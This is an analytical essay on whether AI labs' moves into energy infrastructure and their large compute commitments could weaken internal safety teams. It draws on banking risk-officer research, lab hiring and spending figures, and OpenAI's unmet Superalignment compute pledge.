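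Neither part of the explanation easily accounts for Canada, where many banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian risk officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

Taking more risk after appointing a risk officer can also be reasonable. A bank that understands its risks better can sensibly accept more of them, and a lab with a good safety team may be right to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

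### Titles and real authority

These two studies of banks conflict less than they seem to. Pernell and colleagues tested the effect of simply having a chief risk officer. That is only one of six components in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, and by 2008 it no longer distinguished between companies because all of them had one. In 2009, only 43.5% had that officer among their five best-paid executives. Having a chief risk officer could have encouraged risky derivatives at many banks while a high-ranking officer and an active board reduced losses at some.

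But rank explains only part of the difference. In Pernell's account, banks gave their risk officers real power, and the problem was how the officers used it. That also makes high pay an ambiguous sign, since a bank might pay a risk officer well for stopping bad trades or for finding ways to approve them.

A change in US law allowed a stronger test of the effect of the title alone. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already met these requirements and others had to change, so researchers could study appointments that banks had not chosen to make. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment.

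The new risk committees did not make banks less risky. Appointing a chief risk officer increased some measures of risk, including the risk of extreme losses, but not the use of derivatives or the expected frequency of default. Banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance, or appointed people who weren't qualified to catch serious problems.

This is the best evidence in the banking research on cause and effect, and it should lower expectations of any law that only requires a lab to appoint a safety officer. But a bank that appoints an officer unwillingly can give that officer very little authority, so the evidence doesn't show that authority is useless. Ellul and Yerramilli had suggested that banks might satisfy their supervisors by appointing risk managers "without giving them any real powers".

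Individual banks can be cited as evidence for or against the value of risk officers. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed after a bank run, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. The vacancy may have contributed to the collapse, or it may have been a sign that the bank's leaders weren't paying attention to risk.

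Risk officers with the same job title can also do different work. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that risk staff at some banks wanted to be expert advisers on important decisions, while those at others wanted to make risk a formal part of how the bank measured performance. An adviser's influence depends on whether executives listen, but an officer whose signature is required has some power even when they don't.

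To judge whether a lab's safety officer has real authority, it is therefore more useful to know who can overrule the officer, who sets their pay and whether they can take an objection to the board. An index based on job titles would not have shown that TVA's safety reviewers had lost independence. The banking studies also had to rely on published filings, which rarely record the decisions a risk officer stopped or changed.

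### Harm to outsiders, and harm without a record

Most of these studies measured harm that costs the company money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that one extra workplace injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000, partly because workers want higher wages for dangerous jobs. An airline can lose passengers after a crash. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the losses of a bank's own shareholders. If companies cut safety spending even when the resulting harm costs them money, they have more reason to cut it when the harm falls on people outside the company.

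Because AI safety teams deal mostly with harm to outsiders, financial pressure could have a larger effect at labs than in these studies. But some safety work also improves the product, and a lab short of money would probably protect that work. It would be more likely to cut research into dangers that customers haven't encountered yet.

Past data are also less useful for judging dangers that have never occurred. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss one explanation of the financial crisis, which is that banks judged risks from history and neglected events that seemed unlikely. A safety team warning of something unprecedented has to persuade executives without any record of losses, and financial pressure gives those executives a reason to prefer a more reassuring forecast.

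Researchers also have too little data to measure whether a lab has become less safe. Rose's airline study used 726 yearly observations, with an average of 1.35 accidents each, or about 980 in all. About 120 of those were fatal, which was still too few to estimate precisely how profits affect fatal accidents. Observing ten labs for five years would give only 50 yearly observations, possibly without a single catastrophe.

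The closest substitutes are events and measures frequent enough to count, such as days of testing before a release, serious faults left unfixed at release, and near misses. The lab controls most of these records, so reported near misses could fall because models are safer or because staff have stopped reporting. Testing time is harder to misreport if outside evaluators take part, because they know when they received the model and when the lab released it.

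## How far labs have moved into energy, and who runs that work

Some AI labs have moved much further into energy than others, and one may have started to turn back. If energy work weakens safety teams, the effect should be larger at labs that build or own their power supply than at labs that rent, so comparing them could help test the claim. The comparison is complicated because a lab that signs a new kind of contract usually keeps its old ones and so operates at several levels of integration at once.

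### Anthropic

*The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) explains that Anthropic, like other labs, has relied mostly on data centres built by Amazon, Google and others. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his lab xAI in early 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes an agreement for capacity at two SpaceX sites, and either company can cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice.

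The leases are harder to leave. Anthropic (2025) announced in November that it would build data centres in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack, which it chose partly because Fluidstack could deliver gigawatts of power quickly. The first site under the Anthropic Direct arrangement opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. In *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, Dina (2026) reported in August that the investors Macquarie and GIC would fund and own further US sites and rent them to Anthropic. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.

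The generator purchase takes Anthropic to the fourth level, ownership, but the company does not have the machines yet. Hong reports that they should become available over the next two years.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that even under Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the land, secure the power and manage the buildings. Most of the people who apply for permits and supervise builders therefore work for other companies. Anthropic needs only enough specialists to check the partners' work, a much smaller department than a utility's. It would need more specialists if it installed its own generators.

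Forlini also gives a reason for the change that has little to do with electricity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, but also invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first, or learn about its plans from its orders. Anthropic might therefore want its own sites even if electricity were plentiful, which weakens the link between the first two steps of the argument.

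### OpenAI

OpenAI reached the third level with a $30 billion site in Georgia. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, calls it the first site OpenAI designed and led itself. An 8-gigawatt project in Ohio, with the developer SB Energy and the chip company Nvidia, is closer to the second level because OpenAI will lease the campus. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments.

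OpenAI may be moving back towards leasing. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites reports that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease entire facilities by late August 2026. The Georgia project is still going ahead, so this is a change in emphasis, but it shows that labs can reverse vertical integration fairly quickly. Utilities that own power plants can rarely do that.

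Leasing would not end OpenAI's need for energy staff. In August 2026 the company advertised for someone to lead power trading (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is hiring a power trader for its data centres*). The main task is hedging, or using contracts to limit the damage from price changes. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a price rise of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost about $88 million a year. The trader could agree a fixed price in advance, which protects the lab if prices rise but costs it money if they fall.

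OpenAI's trading post requires at least ten years' experience and pays $181,000 to $285,000 plus equity. The National put the salary for Anthropic's gas job at $405,000. OpenAI's trader would work in the Power & Land team, which is part of data-centre design, and would have no direct reports at first. The trader would decide how much to hedge and also design the risk limits and internal controls. Banks usually separate those jobs so that nobody oversees their own trades. A specialist with no staff has little formal power, though the post could grow into a department if OpenAI becomes more exposed to energy prices.

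### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has designed and built its own data centres for about twenty years. In December 2025 its parent, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, a company that develops power plants alongside data centres. The deal took Google to the fourth level about a year before Anthropic's generator purchase became public. Google also buys electricity from utilities. On November 5, 2026 it promised to pay the full electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data centre in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades, Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

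Meta also builds its own sites, but has mostly contracted for power instead of buying plants. It announced in November 2025 that it was entering power trading, nine months before OpenAI advertised its post. In January 2026 it announced agreements with the power company Vistra and the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo, covering up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035. These agreements put Meta at the third level, with some of a plant owner's long-term risks.

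SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, moved into generation fastest. It ran its first large data centre, in Memphis, partly on gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection, and in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them. According to Forlini, its competitor Anthropic signed a series of deals between May and October 2026 for SpaceX's computing power through 2029.

| Lab | Furthest level | Evidence | Date |
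|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4, once the generators arrive | Reported purchase of generators (Hong) | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | 3 | Designed and led its Georgia site (Constantin) | October 2026 |
| Google | 4 | Alphabet's agreement to buy Intersect | December 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | Builds its own sites; announced contracts for nuclear power | January 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | County permit for turbines in Memphis | July 2025 |

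At Google and Meta, the people who build AI models and the people who buy electricity work in separate divisions. A head of safety at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, therefore doesn't compete with energy staff for the attention of DeepMind's chief executive. At Anthropic and OpenAI, both groups work for the same small leadership team. If energy work weakens safety teams by competing for executives' time, the effect should be stronger at Anthropic and OpenAI than at DeepMind, even though Google has done more energy work than either.

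### The succession at OpenAI

Several people have run infrastructure at OpenAI in a short time. Much of their work was on Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 to build 10 gigawatts of US capacity with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. Peter Hoeschele, who was central to Stargate, and two colleagues left for Meta in 2026. Sachin Katti, who joined from the chipmaker Intel in late 2025, took over Stargate in March.

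Chris Malone joined OpenAI in March 2025 to run the data-centre build-out. He first reported to its president, Greg Brockman, and later to Katti, a vice president. OpenAI then divided his work among three people: Uday Ruddarraju led the data-centre team, Brent Mayo ran construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov led engineering. Malone left in August after 17 months. On October 14 Bloomberg reported that Ruddarraju would take charge of computing and infrastructure. Katti would leave the role within weeks and stay on as an adviser.

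On a simple reading, this contradicts the idea that people who control a bottleneck gain lasting power. Salancik and Pfeffer expected powerful people to use formal authority to keep their positions after a problem had passed, but executives at OpenAI lost theirs while the problem remained. Katti ran Stargate for about seven months, and Malone lost his direct line to the president while OpenAI was still planning some of the largest data centres in the world.

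However, the theory of strategic contingencies is about departments, which can gain power even as their leaders come and go. By October OpenAI had put computing and infrastructure under one person, who probably had broader responsibilities than Malone ever did. The business leaders under Katti also kept their jobs. It would help to know whether Ruddarraju reports to Brockman. If so, the department has kept its access to the top even though Malone lost his.

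Malone's demotion also fits the theory's third variable, substitutability. A landlord can do much of a construction chief's work, so a return to leasing would make that chief easier to replace. The timing fits this explanation, but neither Malone nor OpenAI has given a reason for the departure. TechRadar counted Malone as the fourteenth senior person to leave OpenAI in 2026, and with that much turnover across the company, departures from the infrastructure group are weak evidence about infrastructure.

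Competition for these people may matter more. Hoeschele went to Meta, and Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at xAI, where he worked on a training run that used 100,000 chips. Someone with rare skills can use them to get a better job at another lab instead of more authority at their own. Executives who move every year or two have little time to gain committee seats and allies, so their influence may be less entrenched than that of the finance chiefs of the 1980s. If so, high turnover limits any threat they pose to safety teams.

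### Where the leaders come from

Anthropic's top leadership has changed little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president and board chair, Daniela Amodei, are both co-founders. *Anthropic adds former Microsoft, GM executive Chris Liddell to board* (2026) reported Liddell's appointment that February. He had been finance chief at both Microsoft and GM. The other directors at the time were the two Amodeis, the venture investor Yasmin Razavi, and the technology founders Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Liddell and Razavi had careers in finance or investment, and none of the six directors came from energy or permitting.

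The Long-Term Benefit Trust makes a board of energy executives less likely. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the expertise the trustees should have. In October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees with these backgrounds could still choose directors who understand power plants, but have no obvious professional reason to prefer them.

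The changes are easier to see below board level. Besides the data-centre specialists it hired from Google and Meta, Anthropic recruited Salek, a Google chip veteran, for its computing team in August, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Haranas also lists Microsoft's president of AI platform among the year's hires. Most of these people know about computing or buildings, but few appear from their previous jobs to know about fuel, electricity markets or permits.

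Google and Meta look similar. In December 2025 Google made Amin Vahdat, a computer scientist who specializes in networks, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive. In January 2026 Meta gave its infrastructure programme to Santosh Janardhan, an engineer who already ran its data centres, and Daniel Gross, a technology investor. It also appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former partner at Goldman Sachs, as president, responsible for working with governments on financing and construction. Her role is the most senior of these, and it draws on experience in finance and politics.

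The people with careers in energy have narrower jobs. Lazarov, who leads data-centre engineering at OpenAI, came from the data-centre and energy industries. Google has hired Eric Schubert, formerly of BP, to advise on energy regulation, and Tyler Norris, a Duke University researcher, to work on energy markets. City AM's *Big Tech steps up energy hiring as grid creaks under AI pressure* reports that Google has hired more than 300 people for energy work since 2022, Microsoft more than 570 and Amazon more than 600. Google's 300 would be less than 0.2% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees.

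Impressive titles can also carry little authority. In October, Anthropic advertised for a head of computing in Japan to coordinate sites, power, finance, policy and construction for several gigawatts of capacity. Managers in San Francisco would hire and supervise the specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Compute Country Lead, Japan for Multi-Gigawatt Remit*. Like OpenAI's power trader, the head of computing would have to persuade people who report to someone else.

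SpaceXAI is different because Musk, its chief executive, had built factories at Tesla and SpaceX before founding the lab. A study that counted energy appointments would miss this industrial experience because the lab got it without appointing anyone new.

These names come mostly from news coverage and company announcements, which favour prominent hires. They give moderate support to a weak version of the third step, that labs are creating energy jobs and paying well for them, but little to the stronger version, in which energy specialists move into the top posts. Stimpson's and Zorn's figures suggest that such a change could take ten years or more, so it may be too early to see it.

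### What labs are hiring for

Job postings cover far more people than news about executives does. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the openings at leading labs in early March 2026. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was go-to-market work, meaning sales and supporting jobs.

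| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings in all. About 200 were in go-to-market work and 50 in research. Anthropic had no chip-design openings, but it was hiring several people to oversee outside firms' design and construction of data centres, including a mechanical engineer responsible for cooling. It was also hiring three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

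Sales hiring was therefore much larger than chip hiring at OpenAI, and probably much larger than energy hiring at both labs. This weakens the energy explanation. If safety teams lost influence in 2026, they did so while sales staff were the fastest-growing group around them, and sales staff have a much more direct interest in release dates than people who buy gas. Perrow's finding that sales usually ranked as the most powerful department in industrial firms also counts against the energy explanation. Energy staff could still have influence out of proportion to their numbers, as Crozier's small group of maintenance workers did.

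Like shares of staff, these shares need careful reading, because adding openings in sales lowers research's share even if the number of research openings stays the same. The figures also don't separate safety research from other research, so they can't show whether safety teams are growing.

Denain and Hutcheson point out other weaknesses of job postings as evidence. A posting shows a job the lab wants to fill, not the size of its current team, and one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Postings also miss executives recruited privately and the contractors who do much of the work on data centres. Google DeepMind's postings show little about sales because Google's existing sales staff sell its models.

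These figures also go out of date quickly. The March figures predate OpenAI's power-trading post, and Anthropic had hired its chip veteran by August despite having no chip-design openings in March. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of both labs' postings, updated to November 25, 2026. Counting energy, safety and sales jobs in that archive before and after each big power deal would be an easy way to test the third step. If energy jobs grew while safety jobs kept pace with research jobs, the case for displacement would look weaker.

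### Is power really the bottleneck?

The argument assumes that electricity is what limits the labs' growth. Global Data Center Hub reaches that conclusion about Anthropic, mainly because electricity takes long to arrange. Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, while transformers, turbines and substations can take years to obtain. Hong adds that manufacturers of this equipment face tariffs and limited production capacity.

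Power may not stay the bottleneck, however. Suppose a new site needs 36 months to get power, 24 months for the building and 15 months for the chips. If the lab starts all three at once, the site opens after 36 months. If on-site generators cut the wait for power to 18 months, the site opens after 24 months, and the building becomes the bottleneck. Getting power even faster would not open the site any sooner. An energy team that does its job well can therefore become less critical, unless the lab keeps starting new sites.

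Local consent may be replacing equipment as the hardest thing to get for a power project. Deutscher reports that on November 3, 2026, US voters approved dozens of measures to limit data centres and other AI infrastructure. Buying generators doesn't help a lab that can't get permission for the site. These votes should raise the standing of people who handle permits and community relations more than that of people who buy gas or trade electricity.

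Two days after the vote, OpenAI made promises to the places where it builds, including to pay for the power and grid upgrades its data centres need, publish construction plans and noise projections in advance, and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. It will also cut its data centres' electricity use when demand on the grid is very high.

The promise to reduce electricity use could affect safety teams directly. During a heatwave, somebody has to decide which computing jobs to pause. A lab would probably protect paying customers and pause experiments, including safety experiments. A few hours of this a year would hardly matter, but if it happens often, whoever sets the priorities will have some control over safety research, even if everyone thinks of the priorities as a technical matter.

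Chips could be the bottleneck instead. Anthropic told investors that competition for computing power is intense and that its rivals include some of the world's largest technology companies. But chip supply can grow quickly. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Grid connections are harder to speed up, though Anthropic's generator deal shows that money can sometimes buy a better place in the queue.

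So far the shortages have not stopped growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also lists a case study of Anthropic in which financing was judged unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Capacity might have grown even faster with more electricity, so these figures do not rule out a bottleneck.

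Better algorithms are another reason for doubt, because they can improve a model without more electricity. If they account for most of a lab's progress, the researchers who find them control a more important uncertainty than the people who secure electricity.

AI labs need electricity to run the computers they use for research and for serving customers. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. A shortage of electricity can therefore limit its revenue even while its models keep improving.

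Electricity supply probably limits Anthropic's sales, though it is less clear that it limits the company's research. It is probably a weak constraint at SpaceXAI, which has capacity to rent out. Crozier's reasoning implies that energy staff should gain some influence at Anthropic but have to share it with researchers, chip buyers and sales staff. If energy staff became equally influential at SpaceXAI, a shortage of electricity would be a poor explanation.

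## Spending commitments, and the share that goes to safety

A lab with long-term contracts for computing power has to pay even if customers don't come, which gives executives a reason to resist delay. Anthropic's share-sale filing is the best public record of such contracts because securities law makes a company liable for misstatements in such a filing.

### Where Anthropic's money goes

In the amendment filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in committed spending, nearly all of it for computing power and supporting infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The other columns below are calculated from these figures.

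| Period | Falls due | Average per day | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $194 million | $11.6 billion | $17.4 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $321 million | $19.2 billion | $28.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $82 million | $4.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

The averages leave out contracts that Anthropic has not yet signed. Rijo reported that the company's first amendment, filed on November 2, had put the total at $895.4 billion. The total grew by $5.5 billion in eight days, more than the reported price of the generators.

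The generators cost $3.4 billion, about 0.4% of committed spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments that Anthropic owes for rented cloud computing even if it leaves the capacity unused: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together these payments make up 31% of committed spending and are about 80 times the price of the generators. Anthropic would owe nearly as much if it had never bought the generators.

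Most compute spending goes on the chips inside data centres rather than on the buildings. According to Hong, Anthropic told investors that data centres "represent a smaller fraction of total compute costs".

The price of the generators understates what Anthropic spends on energy, because it leaves out fuel and the electricity that landlords and cloud companies include in their charges. But both are still small by rough estimates. If gas and upkeep cost $40 per megawatt-hour, running all 1.7 gigawatts non-stop would cost about $600 million a year. Over 20 years that is $12 billion, or 1.3% of Anthropic's committed spending.

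The second estimate uses figures for OpenAI from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, and it spent roughly $17 billion on computing power in 2025. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, running the average of those two capacities, 1.25 gigawatts, for a year would use about $660 million of electricity, or 4% of that spending.

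Under the theory of strategic contingencies, energy's small share of the budget is little evidence of how much influence energy staff have. But it is evidence against the idea that delay is expensive because labs buy power plants.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or $137 million a day. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $108 million a day.

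The best-known figure for longer-term commitments comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in November 2025 cited about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's $117 billion a year in its heaviest period. The figure is a poor basis for calculating what a delay would cost OpenAI, because it comes from a social media post more than a year old and Altman did not break it down by contract.

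SpaceX both makes and receives large payments of this kind. Anthropic's deals for SpaceX's computing power are worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini. Under one contract, which SpaceX disclosed in its share-sale filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment site inter.capital. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX owns the chips it rents out under these deals, so it would still bear their cost if Anthropic left. The deals could ease or increase the pressure on its AI division, SpaceXAI. Rent from a competitor makes SpaceX less dependent on its own next model, but losing that rent would make the next model more urgent.

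### What a 60- to 90-day wait would cost

Amodei has proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Anthropic waited that long in the coming year, $11.6 billion to $17.4 billion of its committed spending would fall due during the wait. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion.

The comparison shows how large the payments are, but it exaggerates the cost of waiting, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it waits. Existing models keep earning during a delay, so the cost is the extra profit the new model would have earned, plus any business that rivals win in the meantime and keep.

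Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, which gives a rough idea of the extra revenue at stake. If revenue had stayed flat because Anthropic released nothing new, the company would have lost that amount, which is less than a third of the $17.4 billion that falls due in 90 days. Some of the growth probably came from customers using existing models more, so the true loss would have been smaller.

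It could also have been larger if customers had left. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and that long-term contracts don't cover much of it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. Customers therefore seem to respond to quality within months, so a wait that bound every lab would cost Anthropic less than waiting alone.

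Anthropic can afford to wait. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. With no revenue, that would cover the committed payments for about 20 months, though not salaries and other costs. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

Some of the commitments are also flexible. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic pays later. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or terminable, which would be just under a quarter of the total.

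This flexibility helps more in a long slump than in a short delay. If Anthropic gave SpaceX 90 days' notice on the first day of a 90-day wait, it would stop paying just as the wait ended. Anthropic could drop its more expensive short-term computing power sooner.

Executives' willingness to wait will probably depend on growth. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). To keep the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months at 58% of revenue, it would need to take in about $122 billion. At the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Revenue would have to rise by about 50%, which is close to its growth in the third quarter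 alone.

If revenue stopped growing and stayed at $81 billion a year, it would average $222 million a day, while payments will average $321 million a day from late 2027. A safety team that then asked for a month's delay would be asking executives who were short of cash, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplaces became less safe when companies were short of cash.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic tries to avoid this by planning its commitments around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is a sensible safeguard if the forecasts are good, but nobody has much experience forecasting revenue that grows twelvefold in a year.

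### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known attempt to guarantee a safety team's resources came well before labs bought generators. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

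OpenAI didn't say whether the team would get 20% of the chips every year, 5% in each of the four years, or very little at first and most of its share at the end. The promise also covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of what it would have later.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI closed the team at about the same time.

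Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may remember its worst decisions most clearly. But Leike's public statement supports their account. The refused requests are also better evidence of weak influence than the missed percentage, since a team can fall short of a quota because it has no use for more chips, but this team asked for more.

OpenAI was then renting its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, and had not yet announced Stargate. One of the clearest reported cases of a safety team losing out on resources therefore happened at the first level of integration. The case fits the university studies' finding that power matters most when a resource is scarce, but it does not support the claim that energy work was the cause.

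The wording of the promise also mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because it committed OpenAI to a fixed amount of computing power rather than a continuing share. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 of them at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000, so if OpenAI had kept its promise in full and added nothing, safety's share would have fallen from 20% to about 1.2%.

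This is approximate, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, it shows how quickly a fixed amount of computing power can shrink as a share of a growing total. A promise of 20% of all future computing power would have given the team about 349,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published a measurement of the computing it uses for safety, rather than a spending commitment. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

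The estimate covers a single week, and safety's share would fall in any week when Anthropic was training a large new model. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety, which matters because some safety work also improves the product.

The figure leaves out the chips that serve customers, but it is still an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Twenty researchers who study how a small model reasons might use fewer chips than two engineers running a large training job.

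The figure's main weakness is that there is no earlier one to compare it with. If safety's share was 10% a year before, it has fallen sharply, and if it was 3%, it has doubled. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor measures like this one. Regular figures, checked by those evaluators and based on a fixed definition of safety, would be far more useful than one week's estimate.

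Anthropic's 6% may well represent more computing power than OpenAI's 20%. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic did the same, 6% of its research computing would be 3% of its total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and 3% of that is about 36,000.

### Counting people and papers

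Estimates of the share of staff who work on safety come mostly from outsiders. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), gives what it calls a "rough estimate" for the leading labs. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes the result as about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

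Mentat notes that Olson didn't disclose a counting method or define a safety job. The estimate would rise if it included people who enforce rules on users, work on policy, or spend only part of their time on safety. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures match Olson's, only about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That seems low for two labs with several safety groups each, so Olson probably used a narrow definition.

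The total also includes sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If a third of the 11,000 were researchers, 373 safety staff would equal about 10% of them. Averaging the four labs hides the largest difference, between xAI's handful of people and OpenAI's department.

Three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it does and keeps 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce will nearly halve. Much of the labs' recent hiring has been in sales, so that drop would not show that energy staff had displaced safety staff. A second count using the same method would at least show whether the number of safety staff had risen or fallen.

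Publications provide a longer record. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, running to 2025. Finke had an AI model estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then counted each item as safety or not and fitted a trend for each lab. Safety's share of publications fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind.

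The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but it may reflect the choice of website to search. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. If researchers moved their work there over time, the share on the main site would fall even if they published more safety work overall. Anthropic may also have begun to write more about its products, which would lower the share too.

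Publications probably also overstate safety's share of research on leading models, because labs seldom publish work that would help rivals build stronger models, while safety work is easier to share. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share relative to other labs. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year. Finke acknowledged that the link between published titles and actual effort was doubtful.

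These measurements also can't show the effect of energy work, because Finke's data end in 2025, before Anthropic's generator purchase, and each of the other figures covers a single moment in 2026. They are weak evidence of how much safety work labs do, and even weaker evidence of whether that work influences executives.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Spending on computing power has grown so fast that a safety team can lose most of its share and still have a much larger budget. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) finds that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annualized rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If a lab's spending quadruples each year, as Anthropic's has, its safety budget would double each year even if safety's share halved each year.

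If safety gets 3% of Anthropic's computing power, as assumed earlier, its share of that $40 billion would be about $1.2 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Anthropic spent on all its computing power in 2023, so safety's computing budget would have grown even if it had received the entire 2023 amount.

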